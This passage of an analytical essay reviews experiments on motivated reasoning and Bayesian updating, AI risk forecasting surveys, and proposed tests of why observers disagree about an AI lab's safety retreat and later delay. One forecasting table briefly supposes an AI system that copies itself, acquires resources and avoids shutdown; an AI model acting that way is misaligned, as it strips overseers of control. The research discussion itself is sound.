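Thaler's messages reveal a bias but don't show how people use real evidence. Hill measured this by asking 990 people how likely it was that certain political statements were true, then giving them four signals about each statement, one at a time. Each signal said "true" or "false" and had a 75% chance of being right, which participants knew. Reporting their honest beliefs gave them the best chance of winning money.

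One true statement was that median household income fell by more than 4% in Obama's first term. Democrats gave it an average probability of 50% before the signals and 70% afterwards, while Republicans rose from 63% to 74%. For someone starting at the overall average of 58%, three "true" signals and one "false" one should have raised the probability to about 92%. People learned too little, but both parties moved towards the truth. The gap between the parties narrowed on all six political statements.

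Hill then estimated how much weight people gave to each signal and to their own previous belief. Under Bayes' rule, both weights would be 1:

| Signals | Weight on the signal | Weight on the previous belief |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Those that agreed with the person's first belief | 1.06 | 0.52 |
| Those that disagreed with it | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The weights apply to the logarithm of the odds. Each signal should have tripled the odds or divided them by three. In practice, an agreeing signal multiplied them by about 3.2, and a disagreeing one divided them by about 1.9. This difference is a clear bias, but disagreeing signals still moved people in the right direction.

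The low weight on previous beliefs also works against the bias, because it pulls people back towards 50%. Someone who starts out 60% sure of a statement would, on these estimates, be 62% sure after one signal, averaging over the signals they could expect. Someone who starts out 80% sure would drop to about 76%. So the bias towards agreeing signals does not necessarily make people more and more certain. (Random noise in people's answers might make the weight on previous beliefs look lower than it was.)

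Hill compared signals by whether they agreed with what people already believed, not with what they wanted to be true, so his result is better evidence of confirmation bias than of motivated reasoning. After he accounted for people's initial beliefs, those who identified with a party were no more biased than independents.

Tappin and colleagues adapted Hill's method to test whether clever people are more politically biased, as Kahan's results had suggested. In their first study, 501 people judged 16 political statements, received one signal about each that had a two-in-three chance of being right, and then judged the statements again. They also took a test that measures whether people override a tempting wrong answer. High scorers' final judgments were closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes. High scorers also responded more to politically welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low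 scorers did, but mainly because low scorers believed unwelcome signals slightly too much and welcome ones slightly too little.

*Sorting Fact from Fiction* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, including when the truth contradicted their position. On some topics, however, people with higher ability showed more motivated reasoning. More complex topics also produced more motivated reasoning, and overconfident people responded less to new information. Tappin and colleagues' result may not apply to people who argue about company safety policies, because the policies are complex and many of these people are both able and confident.

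### Knowing in advance which side to argue

Real news does not come with a stated accuracy, so Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments. Their test relies on the fact that the order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule. If a motive affects how people read an argument, the motive should have a larger effect when they acquire it before reading.

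In their first experiment, they asked 1,500 people about six real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents among both parties' politicians, so the experimenters could truthfully present either party as in favour. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, and some saw the endorsements first while others saw the reason first.

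An endorsement from people's own party raised their support for a policy by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party, and a reason in favour raised it by about 5 points compared with a reason against. People also found reasons more persuasive when the reasons agreed with their own view. Researchers have often taken such findings as signs of motivated reasoning, but a person who honestly thinks their party usually supports good policies would show the same pattern. Seeing the endorsement before the reason made no detectable difference. The estimated extra effect was slightly below zero, and the data are precise enough to rule out much more than 1 point.

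People may rely on party endorsements partly because they know little else about a policy. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* supports this with two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, but getting them to think harder did not.

In their second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party endorsements and assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three proposals, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others only afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards were still 7 points more favourable if they had argued for the proposal than against it. Their assigned side cannot have affected how they read the information, but writing the argument may have persuaded them. Among those who knew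 their side in advance, the difference was almost 12 points, and the extra 4.7 points are the evidence of motivated reasoning.

People in this experiment also reported their views after each piece of information. As they read, those who knew they would argue in favour gradually became more positive than those who expected to argue against or did not yet know their side. This gradual shift accounts for about half of the order effect, though Little and Nunnari had not planned the analysis in advance. They did not find that people were significantly better at remembering information that helped their side.

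A known critic or defender of Anthropic who already plans to write about a new policy when they start reading it is in much the same position as the participants who knew their side in advance. Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

Their method cannot detect a motive that shaped someone's beliefs long before the experiment. Someone who came to trust a company because they wanted to will respond to today's news just as someone with good reasons for the same trust would. Little and Nunnari call this kind of motivated reasoning "nearly impossible to detect by any design". A null result in any of these experiments is therefore weak evidence about how people acquired their opinions.

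### The size of the bias

Thaler's results imply an average drift of 4.5 points per message. In Hill's experiment, one signal with the average weight of 0.73 would move an undecided person from 50% to 69%, or 19 points, so the bias in Thaler's results is about a quarter as large as people's ordinary response to one fairly reliable report. In the second experiment by Little and Nunnari, knowing one's side had an extra effect of 4.7 points, while going from entirely negative to entirely positive information moved people by about 10, so the bias was nearly half as large as the response to the information. These comparisons are rough because the questions and scales differ, and the tax that Gelpí and colleagues described had no measurable effect.

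Motivated reasoning is therefore real, but in these experiments it affected beliefs less than evidence did. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that earlier research shows partisan motivated reasoning to be pervasive or inevitable. Motivated reasoning may still account for a noticeable share of existing disagreement. Thaler found that the extra trust people placed in messages favouring one party explained 13% of the variation in their answers to the political questions, compared with 7% for non-political characteristics, including age, sex and income. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the bias produced the answers.

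A small bias could also build up. A shift from 50% to 54.5% multiplies the odds by about 1.2. If this happened at each of ten ambiguous decisions by a company, a supporter who began undecided would end up 86% confident in it, and an opponent who began undecided would end up at 14%. Thaler's participants faced a new question each time, so his experiment does not show whether the shifts accumulate on a single question. One clear signal as reliable as Hill's, given the weight people actually gave it, would cancel about four of these shifts. Outsiders who judge AI companies get plenty of ambiguous evidence and few signals that clear, so even a weak bias has more chances to build up.

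## Surveys and forecasts from people who follow AI

Most of the experiments described so far asked members of the public or students about subjects such as crime, wages and invented diseases. Researchers have also questioned people who study AI and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their answers show some of the beliefs that lead people to interpret a lab's decision in opposite ways, but seldom show how anyone's beliefs changed after a particular event.

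### Two months of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, the median estimate was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments.

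*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes a second attempt. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI argued online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute recruited them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite.

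The question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Converted to odds, the concerned participants' median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. In the first worked example, the supporter's and sceptic's odds differed by a factor of only 16.

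Some of this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI shortly after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Written forecasts from before and after real events are unusual, but the participants explained their own changes, and there was no comparison group.

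When the institute asked each group for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched what the other group had said itself, so ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for the gap. Both groups mentioned that incentives could make AI developers careless. One concerned participant called the leading labs reckless, while a sceptic thought AI experts underestimate how many guardrails there will be. Someone who already thinks labs are reckless will hardly be surprised when one retreats on safety, while someone who expects plenty of guardrails has less reason to think the retreat matters. The study did not test this, because none of its questions concerned a company changing its safety framework.

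### News that would move each side

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 questions that might change people's minds, most of them answerable by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and longer ones on four. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers to five questions. Without any of these events, the median probability of catastrophe was 0.10% for sceptics and 25% for the concerned.

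| Event | Probability of the event: sceptics | Probability of the event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
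| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for at least six months | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year before 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.5% | 26% |

Rosenberg and colleagues judged the METR question the best for bringing the groups together, but they expect it to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If METR has not found them by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that METR will find them, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. Using a probability between the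 two, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by about one point.

But Yael expects no change on average, because under Yael's own forecast the possible rise and fall average out to the current 22.9%, as the martingale property requires. Under Blake's forecast they average about 21%, so Blake can expect Yael's estimate to fall slightly. The predicted convergence is a compromise between their forecasts.

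The growth question divided the 22 participants, who had spent weeks on the subject. If the economy grew that fast, ten would worry more about a catastrophe, eight would worry less, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come.

However, both camps were split. Five of the concerned would worry more and six less, while five of the sceptics would worry more and two less. Growth would therefore not simply push the camps further apart. This resembles Benoît and Dubra's case in which people's hints about the background matter were unrelated to their opinion on the main claim. All these answers are people's predictions of their own reactions, and they could be wrong.

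The groups also disagreed about whom to believe. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not revise their estimates at all if the researchers became less worried. One said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information. These results are evidence of the differences in trust that Henderson and Gebharter assume in their model. If such differences extend to company policies, an alignment researcher's approval of a new safety framework might reassure only some of its readers.

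The question about an international pause comes closest to the disagreement over restraint. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 9% with a pause, while the sceptics' would barely change because they saw little risk to remove. But someone could favour an international pause while agreeing with Kaplan that one company's pause achieves nothing. The answers also don't measure how much good a pause would do by itself, because governments that agreed to one would presumably be taking the danger seriously in other ways too, and most participants seem to have taken such implications into account.

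### Why so much of the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would respond if several of these events happened together, so the 5% is not a limit on the effect news could have by 2030. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. A sceptic with a very low estimate must therefore expect either small changes or rare ones.

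The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median participant in each group gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. But the concerned expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

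Participants in one recorded call came close to identifying the root of the disagreement. Blake thought the future was so complex that many unforeseen things could happen, and put the probability of a catastrophe at roughly one in a thousand. Wesley, a concerned participant, agreed about the complexity but asked why nearly all the unforeseen outcomes should be good. A moderator suggested that they differed over whether things turn out well or badly by default. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle that question, but a person's answer to it could affect how they interpret every ambiguous decision a lab makes.

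### Whether the groups have converged since

Some of the forecasts from 2022 can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of these results was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%.

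The experts predicted AI progress more accurately, but that does not establish that their fears are justified. Across all 38 questions that had been answered, including some on climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to its first repeated question, which asks how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The answers use a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of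 humans.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, although both groups moved up. The averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one level. Those who lowered it may have interpreted the same news differently, followed different news, or answered less carefully. The question is about the size of AI's effects, so a person could raise their answer out of either hope or fear.

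In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they are no longer the more cautious group on AI capabilities. Their median forecast is that by 2028 AI will complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That is two years earlier than the experts' forecast and nine years earlier than the public's. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts expect it in 2050.

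That last forecast is about when most panel members will *agree* that such AI exists. Questions that ask people to predict others' opinions are easy to misread. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its first report on the panel after a critic found an error in how it had presented such a question.

People who agree about the pace of AI progress should disagree less about risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates differ by a factor of five, while the two camps' medians in the 2023 project differed by a factor of 250. The comparison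 is rough because the panel has different members and the question covers a less extreme disaster. Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants the original question again, so these surveys cannot show whether the two camps have converged.

Experts and generalists can agree closely on a specific, near-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists, mostly in biology and medicine, how likely a human-caused epidemic would be in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, and a group of top generalist forecasters gave similar answers. People who disagree about AI's long-term danger may therefore still agree on what a particular test result would mean.

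General optimism about AI is also a poor guide to the harms people expect from it. Nearly 70% of the panel's superforecasters expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Yet the median superforecaster also sees a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, twice the public's figure. Someone with both views could welcome AI and still object strongly when a lab retreats on safety. These questions do not measure trust in a company or beliefs about whether its restraint helps.

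### How forecasters interpreted one company's restraint

The panel did discuss one lab decision, Anthropic's choice to withhold its Mythos model from general release. In May and June 2026, shortly after that decision, the institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. People who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act, while people who expected a late one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

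Both groups could think well of Anthropic, since they disagree about how voluntary restraint affects regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Thomas had disagreed about a similar question in February. Someone who thinks voluntary commitments delay laws might even see some benefit in a lab's retreat from its safety commitments, while someone who thinks such commitments lead to laws would see a further loss. But the forecasters were explaining their predictions, and the institute did not publish what they had predicted before Anthropic withheld the model. Their reasons show that people interpret the decision in opposite ways, but not that the decision changed anyone's mind.

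Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who had predicted early government action could still reasonably conclude that they had been right.

### Changes of mind outside the laboratory

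Polls taken before and after an event come closer to measuring its effect. *Change My View?* cites two from September and October 2018, taken before and after a US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault and he denied it. Before the hearing, 32% of people believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days after it, the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%. Together, the two sides gained the 20 points that the unsure group lost, so the change could have come entirely from undecided people making up their minds. The totals do not show whether anyone who already believed one witness became more confident.

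The study itself looks at individual changes of mind. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes it. Freeborn and two colleagues analysed 3,051 of these discussions, from a collection released in 2016. They used language models to label the replies by persuasive strategy, then estimated which strategies went with badges:

| Strategy in the reply | Association with a badge |
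|---|---|
| Conceding points or offering a compromise | +0.86 |
| Showing empathy | +0.39 |
| Citing authority or expertise | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Using logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging the other person's arguments | −0.37 |
| Changing the subject | −0.48 |

The direction of each strategy's effect is easier to interpret than its size, because the statistical model also lets the effect depend on how likely a change of mind already seemed. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a direct attack brings up the background beliefs on which two people differ, while a concession establishes common ground first. But the same pattern would appear if people simply disliked being attacked. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people concede more to someone who is already wavering.

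Evidence may still persuade people despite the negative figure for logic and evidence. The label may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well, and humans did only limited checks of the labelling. The badges also miss private or gradual changes of mind.

More fundamentally, the forum's users have publicly invited others to change their minds, while people who argue about AI companies, such as prominent critics and defenders of Anthropic, usually have not. The study therefore gives some idea of which replies accompany an acknowledged change of mind, but not of how often a lab's decision leads to one.

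## Tests that would tell the explanations of the disagreement apart

Almost nobody who argued about Anthropic in 2026 had written down their beliefs before each announcement, so their reactions fit several explanations. A researcher would learn far more by questioning a few hundred of them before and after the next decision. The table lists seven tests, roughly from strongest to weakest, with those that rely on observers' own statements of their beliefs ranked above those that require more guesswork. "Different beliefs" covers priors about the lab's motives, causal models of competition, and trust in sources.

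| Test | Different beliefs | Different values | Different information | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record beliefs before a decision, then compare predicted with actual change | Trust changes as each person's own numbers imply: the same way if only priors about motives differ, possibly opposite ways if causal models or trust in sources do | Trust changes alike, but approval differs | The gap shrinks once both people have the same facts | Trust ends up nearer the favoured side than the person's numbers imply |
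| 2. Ask about the opposite decision | It would have moved trust the other way | Approval follows the person's rule about promises | It would have moved trust the other way | Either decision supports the same view |
| 3. Swap the lab's name | A gap that fits the labs' records and positions | No gap, if the person applies one rule to every lab | A gap, if people know more about one lab | A gap larger than the records justify |
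| 4. Track the background belief | It moves as each person's numbers imply, often the same way for both | It moves the same way | It can move differently until both have the same facts | Each side moves towards whatever protects its opinion of the lab |
| 5. Compare several events | People who think restraint works react most to both retreats and delays | A broken promise still counts after later good conduct | Differences shrink as facts become public | Supporters excuse the retreat, and critics dismiss the delay |
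| 6. Score forecasts and measure how much beliefs move | Forecasts improve with feedback, and beliefs move about as much as uncertainty falls | Forecasts agree | Better-informed people score better | Errors keep favouring one side, or beliefs move too much or too little |
| 7. Watch an unfamiliar kind of event | People split along new lines, unless they rely on the same rival sources as before | The split depends on whether the event involves a promise | The split follows who has heard what | People split along the old lines |

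### Recording beliefs before the decision

Before the lab decides, a researcher asks observer A from the worked example for the probability that the lab puts safety first (H), the probability that one lab's restraint does not lower overall risk (R), and the probability of a retreat under each of the four combinations of H and R being true or false. A's answers imply that a retreat should raise A's trust in the lab from 0.60 to 0.70. If A reports about 0.70 after a retreat, the stated beliefs account for the whole change. If A reports 0.85, something besides those beliefs also raised A's trust.

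A test needs more than observers' opinions before and after an event. Tappin and colleagues could tell participants how often a signal was right, but nobody can do this for a change in company policy, so the observers have to estimate the likelihoods themselves.

People can revise a belief by the wrong amount without favouring one side. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who jumps to 0.85 on welcome news might fall just as far on unwelcome news. The researcher therefore has to compare reactions to welcome and unwelcome news of about equal strength and check whether the errors lean one way.

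If they do, the cause could still be either an old belief or a wish. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* distinguishes the two by what determines how much weight a person gives new evidence. In confirmation bias it is their prior belief, and in politically motivated reasoning it is their political leaning. A leaning can also shape both the prior and the weight, which makes the prior look like the cause. The best people to study would be those whose beliefs and wishes conflict, though there probably aren't many of them. Examples are a pessimist who hopes to be wrong and an employee with shares who has lost faith in the company.

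In practice, the actual event never quite matches the one in the questionnaire. The February retreat came with new Risk Reports, and an observer who had given numbers for a retreat without them could fairly say that this was a different event. Asking about several versions in advance would help, as would having one supporter and one critic agree afterwards on which version had happened.

### The decision the lab did not make

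An easier test is to ask observers what they would have concluded if the lab had done the opposite. A and B pass, because each would have changed their view in the other direction if the lab had kept its pledge. Someone who would have lost trust either way fails, but someone who says they would have learned nothing from either decision is consistent.

It is better to ask people about both decisions in advance, because people asked only afterwards can see which answer would be consistent and give it. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Lilley and Wheaton (2024) in which people updated less on information presented as fact than on the same information presented as a hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavourable to their view. Lilley and Wheaton argue that a hypothetical gives people less reason to defend themselves.

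A test could compare how much observers say a lab's decision would change their trust with how much it does when the lab makes it. Suppose a critic says that a six-week delay would raise their trust by 20 points, then reports a rise of only 5 when the delay happens. The 15-point gap would be some evidence of motivated reasoning, unless the real delay came with details that the hypothetical one lacked.

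The questions should separate trust from approval. Someone who believes that companies must keep their word, whatever the consequences, will condemn a dropped pledge and approve of a kept one, but their opinion of the lab's motives need not change.

### The same text under another name

A researcher could write one description of a lab weakening a safety commitment, attribute it to Anthropic for a randomly chosen half of the readers and to OpenAI for the other half, and compare their judgments. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the lab's name, though it would not necessarily show bias.

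An experiment by Darley and Gross (1983), which Benoît and Dubra reexamine, shows what is wrong with this. One group read that a fourth-grade girl called Hannah came from a well-off family, and the other that she came from a poor one. Both then watched the same video of her doing well on some tasks and badly on others. The groups' opinions of her moved apart on four of eight questions, including all three about academic subjects. Benoît and Dubra reply that the groups were in effect judging two different girls. A participant might believe that a child at a rich school will do well in national tests if she concentrates adequately, while a child at a poor school needs exceptional concentration. Seeing adequate concentration would then raise the participant's opinion of the rich Hannah and lower it of the poor one.

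Readers likewise associate a lab's name with its track record. If A gives a second lab a 0.30 probability of putting safety first, and thinks the same four likelihoods apply to it, a retreat should raise that probability to 0.40. A trusts the second lab much less than the first, both before and after a retreat, but a retreat by either lab multiplies A's odds that it puts safety first by 1.52. So the researcher should compare how much each reader's odds changed and ignore their levels.

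Readers can reasonably differ even in these multipliers, because a lab that has kept difficult promises in the past is more likely to have a good reason for dropping this one. Giving all readers the same list of each lab's past conduct would help show how much of the gap depends on such reasoning. It would miss some of the effect, because people who follow the industry know things that are not on the list.

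### Whether the background belief moves too

A motivated reasoner can protect an opinion of the lab by adjusting some other belief. Little models this in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*. In one of his examples, what people believe about a politician's performance depends on how good and how biased they think the newspapers reporting on it are, so someone who wants to think well of the politician may come to think worse of the newspapers. After a safety retreat, a supporter can protect a good opinion of the lab by becoming surer that restraint is futile, and a critic can protect a bad one by becoming surer that restraint works.

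In the example, the retreat should make both A and B more confident in R. If critics like B instead report that their confidence fell, that looks like distortion.

But the same table of likelihoods can require some critics to do exactly this. A retreat is evidence for R only if the observer gives the lab at least some credit to begin with. Writing $h$ for the probability that the lab puts safety first, and treating H and R as independent, the retreat supports R when

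$$0.7h+0.4(1-h)>0.1h+0.6(1-h)$$

which simplifies to $h>0.25$. B started at 0.40, above that threshold. A harsher critic who started at 0.20 and also gave R a probability of 0.10 should end at 0.093. This critic mostly considers labs that put speed first, and such labs are slightly more likely to drop a pledge if restraint works, because outsiders would otherwise hold them to it. So opposite movements on the background belief are suspicious only after the researcher has worked out which way each person should have moved. This makes the test much less useful for people who never gave their numbers.

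### A retreat followed by a delay

Some time after dropping its pledge, the lab in the example delays the training of its next model. The probabilities below are again made up:

| If these hold | Probability of a delay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| H and R | 0.2 | One lab's restraint achieves little, so even a lab that puts safety first seldom delays, though it may want time to fix its own security. |
| R but not H | 0.15 | The lab would delay mainly for convenience or appearances. |
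| H but not R | 0.5 | Restraint works, so a lab that puts safety first often uses it. |
| Neither | 0.1 | A delay costs the lab ground, and it would accept one only under pressure. |

A delay is more probable from a lab that puts safety first whether or not R is true, but the difference is small if restraint is futile and large if it works. A and B begin with the beliefs that the retreat left them:

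| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the lab after the retreat | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Probability of a delay if H is true | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Probability of a delay if H is false | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.43 | 3.56 |
| Trust in the lab after the delay | 0.77 | 0.40 |

The averages in the middle rows have to account for the link that the retreat created between each person's beliefs about H and R. B still thinks R is improbable overall. But if the lab puts safety first, B now sees a 44% chance that restraint is futile, since that would explain why such a lab dropped its pledge. B's probability of a delay from a lab that puts safety first is therefore 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.5, or 0.37.

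After a delay, trust rises by 24 points for B, the critic, and by only 7 for A, the supporter. B believes that restraint works, so B counts dropping the pledge heavily against the lab and a delay heavily in its favor. A thinks one lab's restraint hardly matters, so A learns little from a delay. People who condemned the February retreat *because* they thought a pause would have helped should therefore give the most credit for a real delay. If bias explains the disagreement, a delay should instead delight the supporter and leave the critic unmoved.

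The order of events provides another test. If the delay had come first, B's trust would have risen from 0.40 to 0.75, and the retreat would then have lowered it to 0.40, the same final value as in the table. In the models by Rabin and Schrag and by Fryer and colleagues, the first event affects how people interpret the second, so order can change the final level of trust. A researcher could test this by giving newcomers to the subject the same record of a lab's decisions in different orders and checking whether they end up trusting the lab equally.

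A critic whose trust does not change after the delay may have a good reason, because the delay could be valuable as publicity. Anthropic's delay came days after a record share listing, and Ortutay reported that pressure on the industry to slow down had grown in the preceding months. Suppose that, if the publicity is valuable enough, a lab that puts speed first has a 0.4 probability of delaying whether or not R is true, while a lab that puts safety first decides as before. If B thinks there is an even chance that the publicity is that valuable, B's trust should rise only to 0.21. If B is 90% sure of it, B's trust should stay almost unchanged. If B is certain, it should fall slightly, to 0.14. Heather Cam reacted in roughly this way in November.

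All of that is reasonable, but 90% is also the figure that cancels the delay's effect on the critic's view, and a critic who wanted to keep that view could reach the figure by working backwards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the critic did this or had always sincerely believed the figure, unless the critic stated it before the delay.

Stating the belief about publicity beforehand also commits B to its consequences. Without that belief, B's trust would fall from 0.16 to 0.11 if the lab went ahead without a delay. With it, B's trust would not change, so B can no longer count the absence of a delay against the lab. B should also apply the belief to other labs in a similar position. A critic who accepts these consequences in advance is justified in not trusting the lab more when the delay comes.

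Likewise, a supporter who excuses a retreat by pointing to investor pressure should be asked to say, before the next decision, how much pressure the lab is under and what it would do without it. If A came to share the publicity belief at 90%, the delay would lower A's trust from 0.70 to 0.56. Someone who thinks restraint is futile expects few sincere delays, so a strong publicity motive easily becomes the more likely explanation.

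### Forecasts, and beliefs that move too much

One test is to have A and B forecast events with clear outcomes, such as whether Anthropic begins its postponed training in January or extends the delay. These forecasts can be scored, unlike A's 0.77 and B's 0.40, because no event will settle whether a lab puts safety first. Different beliefs should produce different forecasts at first, but the errors should stop leaning to one side as people see the results and revise the beliefs that misled them. If supporters still expect more restraint than labs show after many corrections, or critics still expect less, bias becomes the better explanation.

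A single wrong forecast means little. In the example, A gave both events higher probabilities than B did (0.55 against 0.41 for the retreat, and 0.19 against 0.14 for the delay), so A would score slightly better on both, but luck could easily explain the difference.

There is also a way to examine beliefs without knowing the truth or what evidence people saw. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. If $\pi_t$ is the probability a person gives a claim at time $t$, they define

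$$\text{movement}=\sum_t(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2,\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$$

Uncertainty is greatest when a person assigns a probability of 0.5 and zero when they are sure. If they follow Bayes' rule, the expected movement in their beliefs over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. Before the first toss, the probability of getting two heads is 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that has disappeared.

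The general proof takes one line. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

$$(2\pi_t-1)(\pi_t-\pi_{t+1})$$

The martingale property means that the second bracket averages zero whatever the person currently believes, so the product does too. The product is positive when a belief drifts back towards 0.5 and negative when it drifts away. In the simple models that Augenblick and Rabin studied, people's beliefs move too much for what they learn if they overreact to news or forget what they already knew, and too little if they underreact or have strong confirmation bias.

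Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 world events from 2011 to 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. This excess movement was also a fairly stable trait. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. Random errors in reporting would have to be implausibly large to produce the 20%.

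The test has serious gaps for observers of AI labs. It needs a lot of data. B made no mistake, yet B's trust went from 0.40 to 0.16 and back to 0.40, a movement of about 0.12 with almost no fall in uncertainty. A single person's record becomes suspicious only after far more movement than that. If someone starts at 0.5 on a question that is eventually settled, their total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and reaching that total would take about 36 swings as large as B's. A single record is never suspicious for having too little movement, because some kinds of evidence do change beliefs in many tiny steps.

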